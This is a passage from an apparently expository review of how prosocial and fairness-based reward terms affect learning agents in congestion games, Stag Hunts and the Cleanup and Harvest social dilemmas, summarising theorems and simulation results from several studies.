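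A small change in the delays removes the indifference. If the slow links were 1% faster, the agent would save only 0.485 by switching, while the harm would still count as 0.5. It would then strictly prefer to stay, and the ratio would be 2.79 instead of 2.8. In the version of the network that gives selfish agents a ratio of 2.5, the same change makes the bad outcome strictly stable at a ratio of 2.49. Piliouras and colleagues accept that strict equilibria attract learners that start nearby. The theorem rules out the exact worst case but not cases almost as bad, and whether those matter depends on the size of their basins of attraction.

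### Learners that overreact

Learning agents can also do worse than the price of anarchy. Suppose two identical roads each have a delay equal to the fourth power of the share of traffic on them. An even split is the only equilibrium and is optimal, with a delay of 1/16. But if all drivers switch each day to the road that was empty the day before, everyone's delay is 1. That is 16 times the optimum, whereas the price of anarchy for selfish drivers with such delays is 2.15.

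These drivers are not no-regret learners, because each would do better by staying on one road, which would be full on half the days and empty on the others, for an average delay of 0.5. The smoothness bound therefore doesn't apply to them, but their mistake is easy to make. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard algorithms, including a form of gradient descent, can fall into cycles or chaos when drivers adjust at a rate suited to the delays they experience. In symmetric networks with delays of degree p, the average delay can then reach 2ᵖ times the optimum. The usual convergence theorems rule this out by assuming a learning rate scaled to the largest possible congestion, which makes drivers slow to respond to ordinary delays.

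Their theorem concerns selfish drivers, but it also matters for prosocial ones. On roads like these, a driver with prosocial weight α perceives every delay as 1 + αp times as large. At α = 1 and p = 4, it responds to differences between roads as if its learning rate were five times as high. Adding prosocial weights without reducing the learning rate could therefore push a stable system into oscillation, even in nonatomic traffic, where the equilibrium theorems most favour those weights.

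### Guarantees, forecasts and rare disasters

Most experiments use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses each agent's actions. Deep reinforcement learning has no general no-regret guarantee. Regret is also awkward to define in a game that unfolds over time, because an agent's action changes the situation the others face later. Replaying the history with a different strategy for one agent while holding the others' actions fixed would describe something that could not have happened.

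Theorists have made some progress in Markov potential games, whose state changes with the agents' actions and which have a potential function like the one in the cost-sharing proof. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) extends learning guarantees from ordinary potential games to these. Full team reward always produces a potential game, since the total reward can serve as the potential function. By contrast, *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, even with two players. Prosocial rewards can thus make it easier for agents to reach an equilibrium, though it may not be a good one.

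Language-model agents fit the theory even less closely, because their instructions can determine whether they play an equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a network link. In their two-agent example, each agent bids 0.5 in equilibrium and nets 0.5, but would net 0.9 if both bid 0.1. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round reached the equilibrium. Agents told that lower bids would help everyone, and advised to match low bids and punish high ones, settled near the highest possible total payoff. The second prompt largely supplied the cooperative strategy, so this result is better evidence of what the agents can do with advice than of what they would do without it. In larger groups, where agents could see only the combined bids, they did not get close to the best outcomes.

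Average-case results can also be poor forecasts, because they draw starting points uniformly at random by convention, while real agents may begin with shared habits, copied software or the same pretraining, like the ten agents accustomed to facility B. The choice of game matters as much as the starting points, as the contrast between the coordination games and the Stag Hunt shows. There is also little field evidence. In 2014, Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism raises or lowers inefficiency, and they doubted that anyone could control for all the variables.

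The basins in the actual game are better evidence of what will probably happen than the price of anarchy of its class. When the price of anarchy rises, the guarantee weakens, but the typical outcome may improve. Averages, however, can hide outcomes that a designer cannot accept. If an operator deployed a thousand independent pairs of selfish agents on the two data links, with random starting points, the average cost would be within 3% of the optimum, but about 45 pairs would be stuck on the expensive link. That hardly matters when being stuck costs 2 a day. If it meant a collision or a power failure, the operator would need to rule out the bad equilibrium, however small its basin, or control where the agents start.

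## Simulations of learning agents in coordination games

In a Stag Hunt, a prosocial weight can leave the price of anarchy unchanged and still make learning agents much more likely to reach the good outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a version in which the safe option is foraging for mushrooms. They vary the payoff for hunting alone, which is −2 here:

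| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that its partner will hunt. A selfish agent hunts if

2p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 1

which means that p must be at least 0.75. At α = 1, the agent compares totals instead, and hunts if

4p − (1 − p) ≥ −p + 2(1 − p)

which requires only p ≥ 0.375. For weights in between, the threshold is 0.75/(1 + α).

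The change arises only when the partner hunts. If the agent forages then, the partner's payoff falls by 4, and a prosocial agent counts that loss. If the partner forages, it gets 1 whatever the agent does, so the prosocial weight adds no reason to hunt.

Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that each agent starts with some belief p, chooses the better action given that belief, and raises or lowers p after seeing what its partner did. If both agents start above their thresholds, both hunt, and their beliefs only get stronger. If both start below, both forage for good. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on how fast each of them learns. With starting beliefs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shares are:

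| | Both hunt from the start | Both forage from the start | Depends on learning speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with α = 1 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with α = 1 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Joint foraging remains an equilibrium in every row. Even at α = 1, an agent that switches to hunting alone lowers the total from 2 to −1. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/2 = 2 throughout, although the share of starting points from which the agents end up foraging falls from 56% to 14%.

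### One prosocial agent can be enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer write an agent's reward as (1 − a) × its own + a × the other's, so α = a/(1 − a). Their "fully prosocial" agents have a = 0.5, or α = 1. Their experiments compare only these agents with selfish ones.

Their theorem covers two-player Stag Hunts in which a lone hunter never leaves its foraging partner worse off than if both had foraged. In these games, raising either agent's prosocial weight α enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting. If the lone hunter benefits its partner, hunting becomes the better choice whatever the partner does once α reaches the lone hunter's loss divided by the partner's gain. In the game above, the partner gains nothing, so no finite α is enough. The theorem extends to games with more than two strategies if every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt.

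In a Stag Hunt, a designer who controls one agent can benefit from making it prosocial, even if the designer cares only about that agent's material payoff. The selfish partner also prefers the cooperative outcome, unlike a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it starts hunting stag once it has seen the prosocial agent do so often enough.

To test this, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more probable when it earns more reward. Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty for hunting alone was high. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed joint hunting. The uniform-belief calculation would not have predicted such similar results, since it gives 16% for one prosocial agent and 39% for two. But it leaves about half of the starting points undecided in both cases, and learning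 could lead from those to joint hunting.

The risk that selfish agents settle on foraging is well established. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how often policy gradient finds joint hunting from random starting probabilities. With the payoffs above, their limit is 44%, the sum of the first and last columns for selfish agents. It falls towards zero as the payoff for hunting alone gets worse.

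### Larger groups

With five agents, the effect of a prosocial weight depended on who played with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer had each agent choose one action and play it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents play only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even several might not help.

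The threshold of 0.75 explains the difference. An outer agent in the star has one neighbour, so once the centre reliably hunts, hunting is the outer agent's best choice. In the fully connected network, a selfish agent needs three of its four neighbours to hunt, and one prosocial agent that always hunts is only one of those three.

Prosocial weights did worst in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives

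A × (the lowest effort in the group) − own effort

When A is above 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5. Players still coordinated poorly on that outcome even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

Part of the reason may be that the weights were small. Peysakhovich and Lerer combined each player's reward with the average of all five rewards. If the two parts count equally, as in their other experiments, α is only 1/6. But a larger weight would not have solved the problem. Suppose A = 2 and the players begin by choosing efforts at random. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 raises the group's lowest effort only if the other four all choose 5, a 1 in 1,296 chance. The best reply to random play is an effort of 0 for a selfish player, 1 at α = 1/6 and 2 at α = 1. If the group then settles on 2, a player that tries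 3 alone loses reward through the extra effort and helps nobody, so even full team reward leaves the group far from the optimum.

### Games that unfold over time

In a matrix game, an agent can hunt simply by choosing to. In a simulated world, it first has to discover how. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested four such games, three of them on a five-by-five grid:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, plants are worth 1 point. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, gives each agent 5 points if they step on it together, and injures an agent that steps on it alone.
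- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. An agent that waits for a plant to mature risks losing it to the other.
- In Escalation, both agents earn a point each time they step together onto a lit square. If one agent breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.
- Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari game. Both players earn a point for every hit, and when one drops the ball, the other pays a penalty that grows with the number of hits. The agents learned from the screen's pixels over 380,000 games.

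Prosocial agents coordinated better in all four games, and higher risk made coordination rarer. In the two Escalation games, the agent that breaks the streak receives no penalty, so the other agent's penalty affects its reward only if it is prosocial. Payoffs in these games changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can cooperate for any number of steps. In the other two games, pairs tended to cooperate always or never.

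The effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt, and in Harvest when the risk was extremely high. One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. A prosocial term can make joint success more valuable, but the agents must first achieve it by chance. Agents that move at random often come across mature plants but rarely step on the stag together. The agent being chased usually meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it, even if it is prosocial. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt.

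Tang and colleagues were more critical of reward sharing, calling it "insufficient for solving complex temporal games". They raised the value of plants, the safe food in Markov Stag Hunt, from 1 point to 2 and compared several training methods over three runs each. Agents with a fully shared reward (α = 1) ended with much lower payoffs than agents trained by reward randomization. That method trains many pairs of agents on randomly altered rewards, selects the pair that does best in the original game, and trains it further there. The altered rewards can include points for joint hunting but none for plants, which makes joint hunting much easier to discover.

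Their tests in Agar.io, an online game where players grow by eating smaller cells, had mixed results. When losing mass carried a penalty, a shared reward reliably led two players to hunt together. Further training on their individual rewards then raised each player's score from 3.8 to 4.3, because they learned when hunting alone was more efficient. Without the penalty, the smaller player in a pair with a shared reward learned to wait in a corner until its partner ate it. In that setting, removing the bonus for eating each other worked better than sharing the reward. Without that bonus, players scored 6.0 with individual rewards and 5.1 with a shared reward.

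Risk aversion can also determine which equilibrium selfish learners reach. In a nine-by-nine grid version of the Stag Hunt, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports team returns near 60 for the least risk-averse agents, which hunted stag, and near 20 for the most risk-averse, which hunted hare. But the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply when their partners behaved erratically, while the hare hunters' barely changed. A prosocial weight that steers agents towards stag would expose them to the same risk. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise a selfish reward if the partner can't adapt well enough to learn to hunt stag. They also warn that noise in others' payoffs can slow learning, as it can with a full team reward.

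Training on a collective reward does not always make agents more likely to choose stag. One language model's share of stag choices fell from 98% to 56% while it trained on such a reward (*Avalon-M1*, 2026).

### Gifts between selfish agents

A designer can't give prosocial rewards to agents that belong to someone else. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) left every agent selfish but let it give away some of its reward alongside its usual action. A gift always lowers the giver's reward, so no agent gives anything in equilibrium. Wang and colleagues prove that a one-shot game has the same pure equilibria with gifts as without them, so any benefit must come from gifts that agents make while they are still learning.

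The agents learned with deep Q-networks, which estimate the reward of each action, and could give gifts of 10. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended in joint hunting. The low-risk game is the one at the start of this section.

| Game | Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk | −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
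| High risk | −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three agents | −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four agents | −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous, and riskier games needed larger gifts. The small drop in the low-risk game could be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four fifths of two-agent runs ended in foraging.

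Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to early gifts making hunting less risky. That can't be the full explanation, because an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages. A gift therefore doesn't change which action yields more reward, and the gains must depend on how gifts alter the course of learning.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) re-tested gifting and found less benefit. The agents learned with simulated quantum circuits and played a low-risk Stag Hunt for 50 rounds at a time. When gifts came out of the giver's reward, the agents soon stopped giving and did not learn to hunt in response to cooperation. Gifts from a separate budget partly succeeded. The smaller benefit fits the low-risk result of Wang and colleagues, but the gifts were also only a tenth as large as theirs and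 the learners were very different.

Other agents in the same experiment sent each other reward tokens when their own situation was steady or improving. Agents hunted near-optimally under most versions of this scheme. The tokens resemble a prosocial term more closely than gifts do, because they make each agent's reward depend on how well its partner is doing.

### Why the same weight helps in one game and harms in another

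On the two data links, by contrast, a prosocial weight makes the bad equilibrium harder to avoid. The belief calculation works for both games:

| | Stag Hunt | Two data links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that tries the better option alone | gets −2 | pays 3 |
| Agent left behind | gets 1, as before | pays 5, up from 2.5 |
| Belief needed at α = 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Belief needed at α = 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
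| Both choose the better option from the start, α = 0 | 6% | 77% |
| Both choose the better option from the start, α = 1 | 39% | 39% |

The figures for α = 1 match because the totals in the two games differ by 7 in every cell. Full team reward therefore turns them into the same game, which helps the stag hunters but hurts the agents on the links.

In a symmetric game with two agents and two actions, the effect of a prosocial weight on the basins of attraction depends on which agent does worse when they choose differently. The weight brings their rewards closer together. In the Stag Hunt, the lone hunter does worse than the forager, so the weight makes hunting less risky and foraging less attractive. On the links, the agent that moves to X alone does better than the one it leaves on Y, so the weight makes moving less attractive. If both do equally badly, as in the coordination games where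 mismatched agents get nothing, the weight has no effect on the basins.

Whether the bad equilibrium survives depends on how one agent's switching alone affects the agent who stays. If the switch harms that agent, the result is the trap that Chen and colleagues found in cost sharing. In the Stag Hunt above, the switch doesn't affect the agent who stays, so joint foraging remains an equilibrium at every α.

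A prosocial reward term removes the bad equilibrium if an agent that cooperates alone benefits its partner enough. In the Stag Hunt of *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025), mutual defection gives both agents 0, while a lone cooperator gets −0.6 and its partner 0.9. When each agent adds α times its partner's reward to its own, mutual defection is stable at α = 0.2 but not at α = 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.9 exceeds 0.6. In the Stag Hunt that Panageas and Piliouras analysed, a lone stag hunter and its partner together get as much as two hare hunters. At α = 1, hunting stag is therefore better whenever there is any chance that the partner will do so too, and the share of starting points that lead to joint stag hunting rises from 26% to practically all.

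The two effects can also point in opposite directions within one game. Suppose a lone hunter in the first Stag Hunt scares off some of the food, so that its foraging partner gets 0.5 instead of 1. Switching alone from joint foraging to hunting now lowers a selfish agent's reward by 3 and a prosocial agent's (α = 1) by 3.5, so the prosocial agent has a stronger incentive to stay at the bad equilibrium. But the prosocial agent needs to believe only that its partner will hunt with probability 0.39, compared with 0.67 for the selfish agent, before it prefers to hunt. The share of starting points at which both agents hunt therefore rises from 11% when both are selfish to 37% when both are prosocial.

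## Simulations of learning agents in social dilemmas

In a game with an incentive conflict, which the Stag Hunt lacks, a prosocial term has to outweigh what each agent gains by defecting. Researchers have mostly studied this in two grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents earn one point for each apple they eat.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup (spelled Clean Up in the SocialJax suite) models a public good, which benefits everyone but requires a sacrifice from whoever provides it. Apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and agents get no reward for removing it. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents start with so much waste in the river that no apples grow until someone cleans it.

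Harvest is a game about a shared stock of apples, unrelated to the plant game of the same name in the previous section. An apple regrows only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance of regrowth in each step is 5% with three or more such apples, 2% with two, and 0.5% with one. If a group strips a patch, the patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

In both worlds, an agent can also fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points and costs the shooter 1.

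Cooperating and defecting each take a series of moves in these worlds, so nobody can simply write down a payoff table. Hughes and colleagues instead altered the worlds to force one behaviour or the other, for example by removing some agents' ability to clean or stopping some from eating apples in sparse areas. After training, they plotted what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of other cooperators. Both worlds met the paper's conditions for a social dilemma.

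Selfish learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In the Cleanup experiments of McKee and colleagues, selfish populations ended with a total return of about −10. They began by fining one another at random and learned to stop, but they never learned to keep the river clean. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues found that selfish agents ate their apples at step 46 on average, after which few were left.

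Cooperation is hard to learn partly because agents have an incentive to defect and partly because its benefits are delayed. An agent that eats an apple is rewarded at once, while the benefit of cleaning the river or sparing an apple comes many steps later and goes mostly to others.

### Guilt works in one world and envy in the other

Hughes and colleagues gave agents the inequity-averse reward from the first section, which has an envy weight v and a guilt weight g. The formula compares running totals, which change at each step as follows:

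running total now = γλ × running total one step ago + reward now

The constant γλ is below 1, so old rewards fade. Each agent can see everyone's running total.

This smoothing lets small weights have large effects. If totals fade by 2% a step, an apple adds about 50 to the comparison over time. At g = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of all the others then loses 2.5 points to guilt, more than the apple was worth. The best weights Hughes and colleagues found were v = 5 and g = 0.05.

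They tested guilt and envy separately, and their learning curves show a clear pattern:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt, all five agents | large rise in total return | small rise |
| Envy | no improvement | larger rise, even with one envious agent |

Guilt suits Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can help the others catch up by cleaning, which grows apples for them to eat. In the successful groups, two of the five agents did a lot of cleaning. In Harvest, sparing an apple does not reliably narrow the gap, because the effect depends on the constantly changing pattern of apples.

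Envious agents fine those that over-harvest, which teaches the over-harvesters to eat less. In Cleanup, fines can discourage free-riding, but they don't make cleaning more attractive.

Envy is also wasteful. Hughes and colleagues say that the envious groups in Harvest lost "huge amounts" of their collective resource to fines. In a smaller test with two agents in separate rooms, an envious agent learned to press a button that destroyed its richer neighbour's apples, even though it gained nothing.

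### Faster feedback as well as different incentives

Temporal credit assignment, or working out which past action caused a present reward, is hard in these worlds because the harm from defection shows up late. Hughes and colleagues claim that inequity aversion helps partly because a free-rider receives a guilt penalty or a fine soon after it pulls ahead, so it doesn't have to discover the eventual shortage of apples by itself.

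To test this, they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared in both. A delay leaves the sum of the penalties much the same, so a change in incentives can't be the whole explanation. But a late penalty may also arrive when the agent is doing something useful, and so discourage the wrong behavior. The experiment therefore shows that timing matters, but not how much of the original gain came from faster feedback.

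Their appendix also contains a small model of the incentives. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, which is more. A guilty defector loses g × (d − c) × the share of the group that cooperates. Cooperation then pays even in the short run if

g × share of cooperators > 1

A weight of 0.05 can satisfy this condition only because agents compare running totals, which are many times larger than single rewards. The condition also requires a good number of cooperators from the start. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest, which would explain why guilt helped so much more in Cleanup.

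### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues used the target-angle reward, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own misses a target. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. Their HarvestPatch world is a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

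| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

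An equality of 1 means that everyone earned the same, and 0 means that one agent earned everything.

When all agents in a population were equally altruistic, their total reward was high but very unequally distributed. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some had to eat them. Most agents settled into doing the prosocial work, while a few specialised in eating, and they kept these roles whichever partners they drew.

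McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the striking result for Cleanup could come from the mean angle instead of the mixture. The only mean that both kinds of population share is 45°, where neither achieved anything in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The data fit the idea that agents should be slightly less than fully altruistic about as well as the idea that agents should differ.

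Tuning doesn't explain the advantage of the mixed groups in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on uniform altruists and kept the one with the highest return, which if anything favoured the altruists.

### Why full sharing can be harder to learn from

Giving every agent the full team reward removes the incentive conflict but adds a second credit-assignment problem. Besides working out which past actions led to a reward, learners must work out which agents were responsible for it. Du and colleagues say that individual rewards are easier to learn from, but that games with individual rewards have many bad equilibria.

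A rough calculation shows how much a prosocial weight slows learning. Suppose seven agents' rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount. An agent learning to pick apples has to detect a gain of one point against the fluctuations in its whole reward. With a prosocial weight of α, the variance of that reward is 1 + 6α² times a selfish agent's, and the number of trials needed grows in proportion. The agent therefore needs 1.2 times as many trials as a selfish agent at α = 0.2, 3.9 times as many at α = 0.7 and 7 times as many at α = 1.

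More sharing makes cleaning easier to learn but eating harder, and a group needs both. Cleaning benefits the other agents, so a higher α gives that benefit more weight, which outweighs the extra noise. The difference reward described in the section on design theory would remove much of the noise, but the designer would have to estimate what the group would have earned without the agent.

Several studies have found that less than full sharing works best. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided a population into teams and gave each agent a weighted average of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. They call the three weights the agent's credo. They tested learners in Cleanup and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Populations in which agents gave some weight to themselves or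 their teams could earn over 30% more than populations with a fully shared reward, and two such settings also had high equality.

Agents with these weights are less communal than the numbers suggest. In a group of six with no team component, an agent that puts 0.8 on the population's average reward and 0.2 on its own has a prosocial weight of only 0.4, because the average already includes a sixth of its own reward.

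Radke and colleagues also calculated that, in a single round, an agent that cares only about its team should cooperate if its chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. With b = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is one third. But their agents learned to cooperate in several settings where such calculations favoured defection.

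The results of Radke and colleagues' simulations seem at odds with the theorems of Han and colleagues, in which agents loyal only to their own group have worse guarantees than selfish or fully prosocial ones. But the theorems concern the worst equilibrium, which doesn't depend on how hard a reward is to learn from, while this difficulty may greatly affect the simulations.

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) had already studied how to balance individual preferences against a shared objective. Radke and colleagues cite work in which groups with a single task performed best when agents also considered their own preferences.

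### The least sharing that is enough

If sharing rewards has drawbacks, a designer may want as little of it as possible. Willis, Du and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*. Their measure is close to the selfishness level, but is expressed as the proportion of its reward that each agent passes on.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with n players from the first section, the threshold weight is α = c/(b(n − 1)), where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to each of the others. With reward exchange, the largest share of its reward that each agent can keep is then

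s = b/(b + c)

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, each agent can keep up to three quarters of its reward, whether the group has two members or ten.

This threshold is the minimum needed to make cooperation the better choice, but agents may need more to learn to cooperate. Just above the threshold, cooperation is better by a tiny margin, which an agent can easily miss among the fluctuations in its reward. Environments like Cleanup also have no formula for b and c, so a designer would have to estimate them from simulations, such as the ones with forced behaviour.

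### Rewards that combine altruism and fairness

Newer work tries to avoid the division into workers and eaters by building fairness into the prosocial term. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, have each agent maximise

log(own return) + α × (sum of the logs of the others' returns)

The logarithm makes an extra apple count for more when it goes to an agent that has few.

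Using logarithms has a mixed effect on incentives. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section illustrates this, with 10 added to every payoff because logarithms need positive numbers. With the ordinary weighted sum, cooperation becomes stable and mutual defection becomes unstable at the same weight, 1/3. With logarithms, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium at α = 0.28, but mutual defection remains one until α reaches 0.40. The logarithm gives more weight to an exploited agent's loss, which discourages agents from exploiting others but also from being the first to cooperate. The thresholds with logarithms depend on the constant added, while the weighted sum's threshold does not.

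Xu and colleagues tested the reward in Cleanup with seven agents. At α = 1, groups with the fair objective ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, compared with about 40 for groups that simply shared the total. Under the shared total, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. The calculation above would predict this, because full sharing makes eating the hardest skill to learn.

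They then varied α, the weight of the fair objective. Agents ate the most apples with α = 0.7, fewer with α = 0.2, and the fewest with α = 1. With a second learning algorithm, the best weight was 0.5, though those results were very noisy.

Xu and colleagues compare the two objectives only at α = 1, where sharing the total reward suffers most from the credit-assignment problem. They don't report results for an ordinary weighted sum at α = 0.7 or for inequity-averse agents. Some of the fair objective's advantage may therefore come from giving other agents' rewards less weight in each update, which they offer as part of the explanation. Training also lasted only 300,000 steps, which favours rewards that agents can learn from quickly.

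Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, do include inequity-averse agents. (The paper came out only in July 2026, but its text and its baselines date from 2022.) For two agents, their reward is

(k × own^ρ + (1 − k) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here k measures selfishness, and a lower ρ means more concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. They apply it to the future returns an agent expects, whereas Hughes and colleagues compare what agents have already earned.

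They set k to 0.3, so when both agents have the same return, each values a unit of the other's return as much as 2.3 units of its own. This is much more altruistic than full team reward. The weight also depends on how returns are distributed. With ρ = 0.2, their choice for Cleanup, it falls to about 0.8 if the other agent's return is four times as large as the agent's own, and rises to about 7 if the other's return is a quarter as large.

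| Reward | Cleanup: points per step | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest: points per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism with fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Shared total | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |

These figures are for pairs of agents, and the Cleanup figures come from a hard version in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the new reward. Sharing the total reward beat selfishness in both environments. It can fail badly in larger groups, but with only one partner it adds relatively little noise.

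In Harvest, Wei and colleagues used a single random seed for every method, so the gap between inequity aversion and selfishness could be due to chance. They also tuned k and ρ for each world but didn't report the envy and guilt weights of their inequity-averse agents. Their variations suggest that the results in Harvest came mostly from altruism. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference there, while lowering k prevented the agents from running down the stock.

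### Inequity aversion in newer tests

Mohamed and colleagues made the most careful comparison so far, training each kind of agent eight times on random seeds they had not used for tuning. They used five agents in Cleanup and seven in Commons Harvest, another version of Harvest.

| Reward | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
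| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Own plus others' average | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Angle form | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Inequity aversion still helps in Cleanup, nearly quadrupling the total that selfish agents achieve. Adding the others' rewards to each agent's own produces about 60% more apples than that, but also extreme inequality. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

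In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten seems to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Agents with a strong guilt penalty therefore stopped eating altogether during tuning, and Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak one. The look-ahead in the last row corrects the comparison by adding each agent's expected future reward to its running total. The agents with look-ahead also estimated one another's rewards with a model of their own. Each of the five did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

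The look-ahead depends on seeing the whole map. When agents saw only a 15-by-15 window, it misjudged the others' prospects, and cooperation collapsed.

In Commons Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion failed completely. Total reward averaged −1,935, although this figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval extending more than 4,500 in either direction. Only fines can push the total below zero, and envious agents had a reason to keep imposing them. But a second measure, which is high only when all agents do reasonably well, was close to zero with a narrow interval, so these groups did badly even in runs without ruinous fines.

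That result seems to conflict with the success of envy in the 2018 version of Harvest. The newer test had more agents, a different map and a different learning algorithm, and all its agents were inequity-averse, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that a single envious agent could be enough. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so a designer can't yet assume that envy will protect a shared stock.

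Adding the other agents' rewards to each agent's own tripled the total in Commons Harvest, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 points. Part of the gain from a social term may also be unrelated to concern for others. When Mohamed and colleagues only scaled up each agent's own reward, as a control, the total rose from 211 to 302 and the poorest agent did better than under any of the prosocial rewards.

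### Tuning, partners and group size

In all these experiments, researchers fitted the rewards to the game. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings for Cleanup with five agents and tuned again for other group sizes. McKee and colleagues needed a penalty twice as strong in HarvestPatch as in Cleanup. The experiments show how well a prosocial term can work when a designer can run the exact game many times to tune it, which is hard to do outside a simulator.

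The simulations also cover few environments. Besides variants of Cleanup and Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues used Escape Room, where at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, to open a door that gives 10 to each agent waiting at it. If two agents are already pulling and two are waiting, a third puller loses 1 and brings the others 20, so any α above 0.05 is enough to make pulling worthwhile. A lone puller helps nobody, so the agents must also coordinate. Selfish agents never reliably escaped. Agents that added the others' rewards to their own reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever and lost 1 every time.

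The agents in these studies played the final tests with partners they had trained alongside, so a good score may depend on habits that unfamiliar partners would not share.

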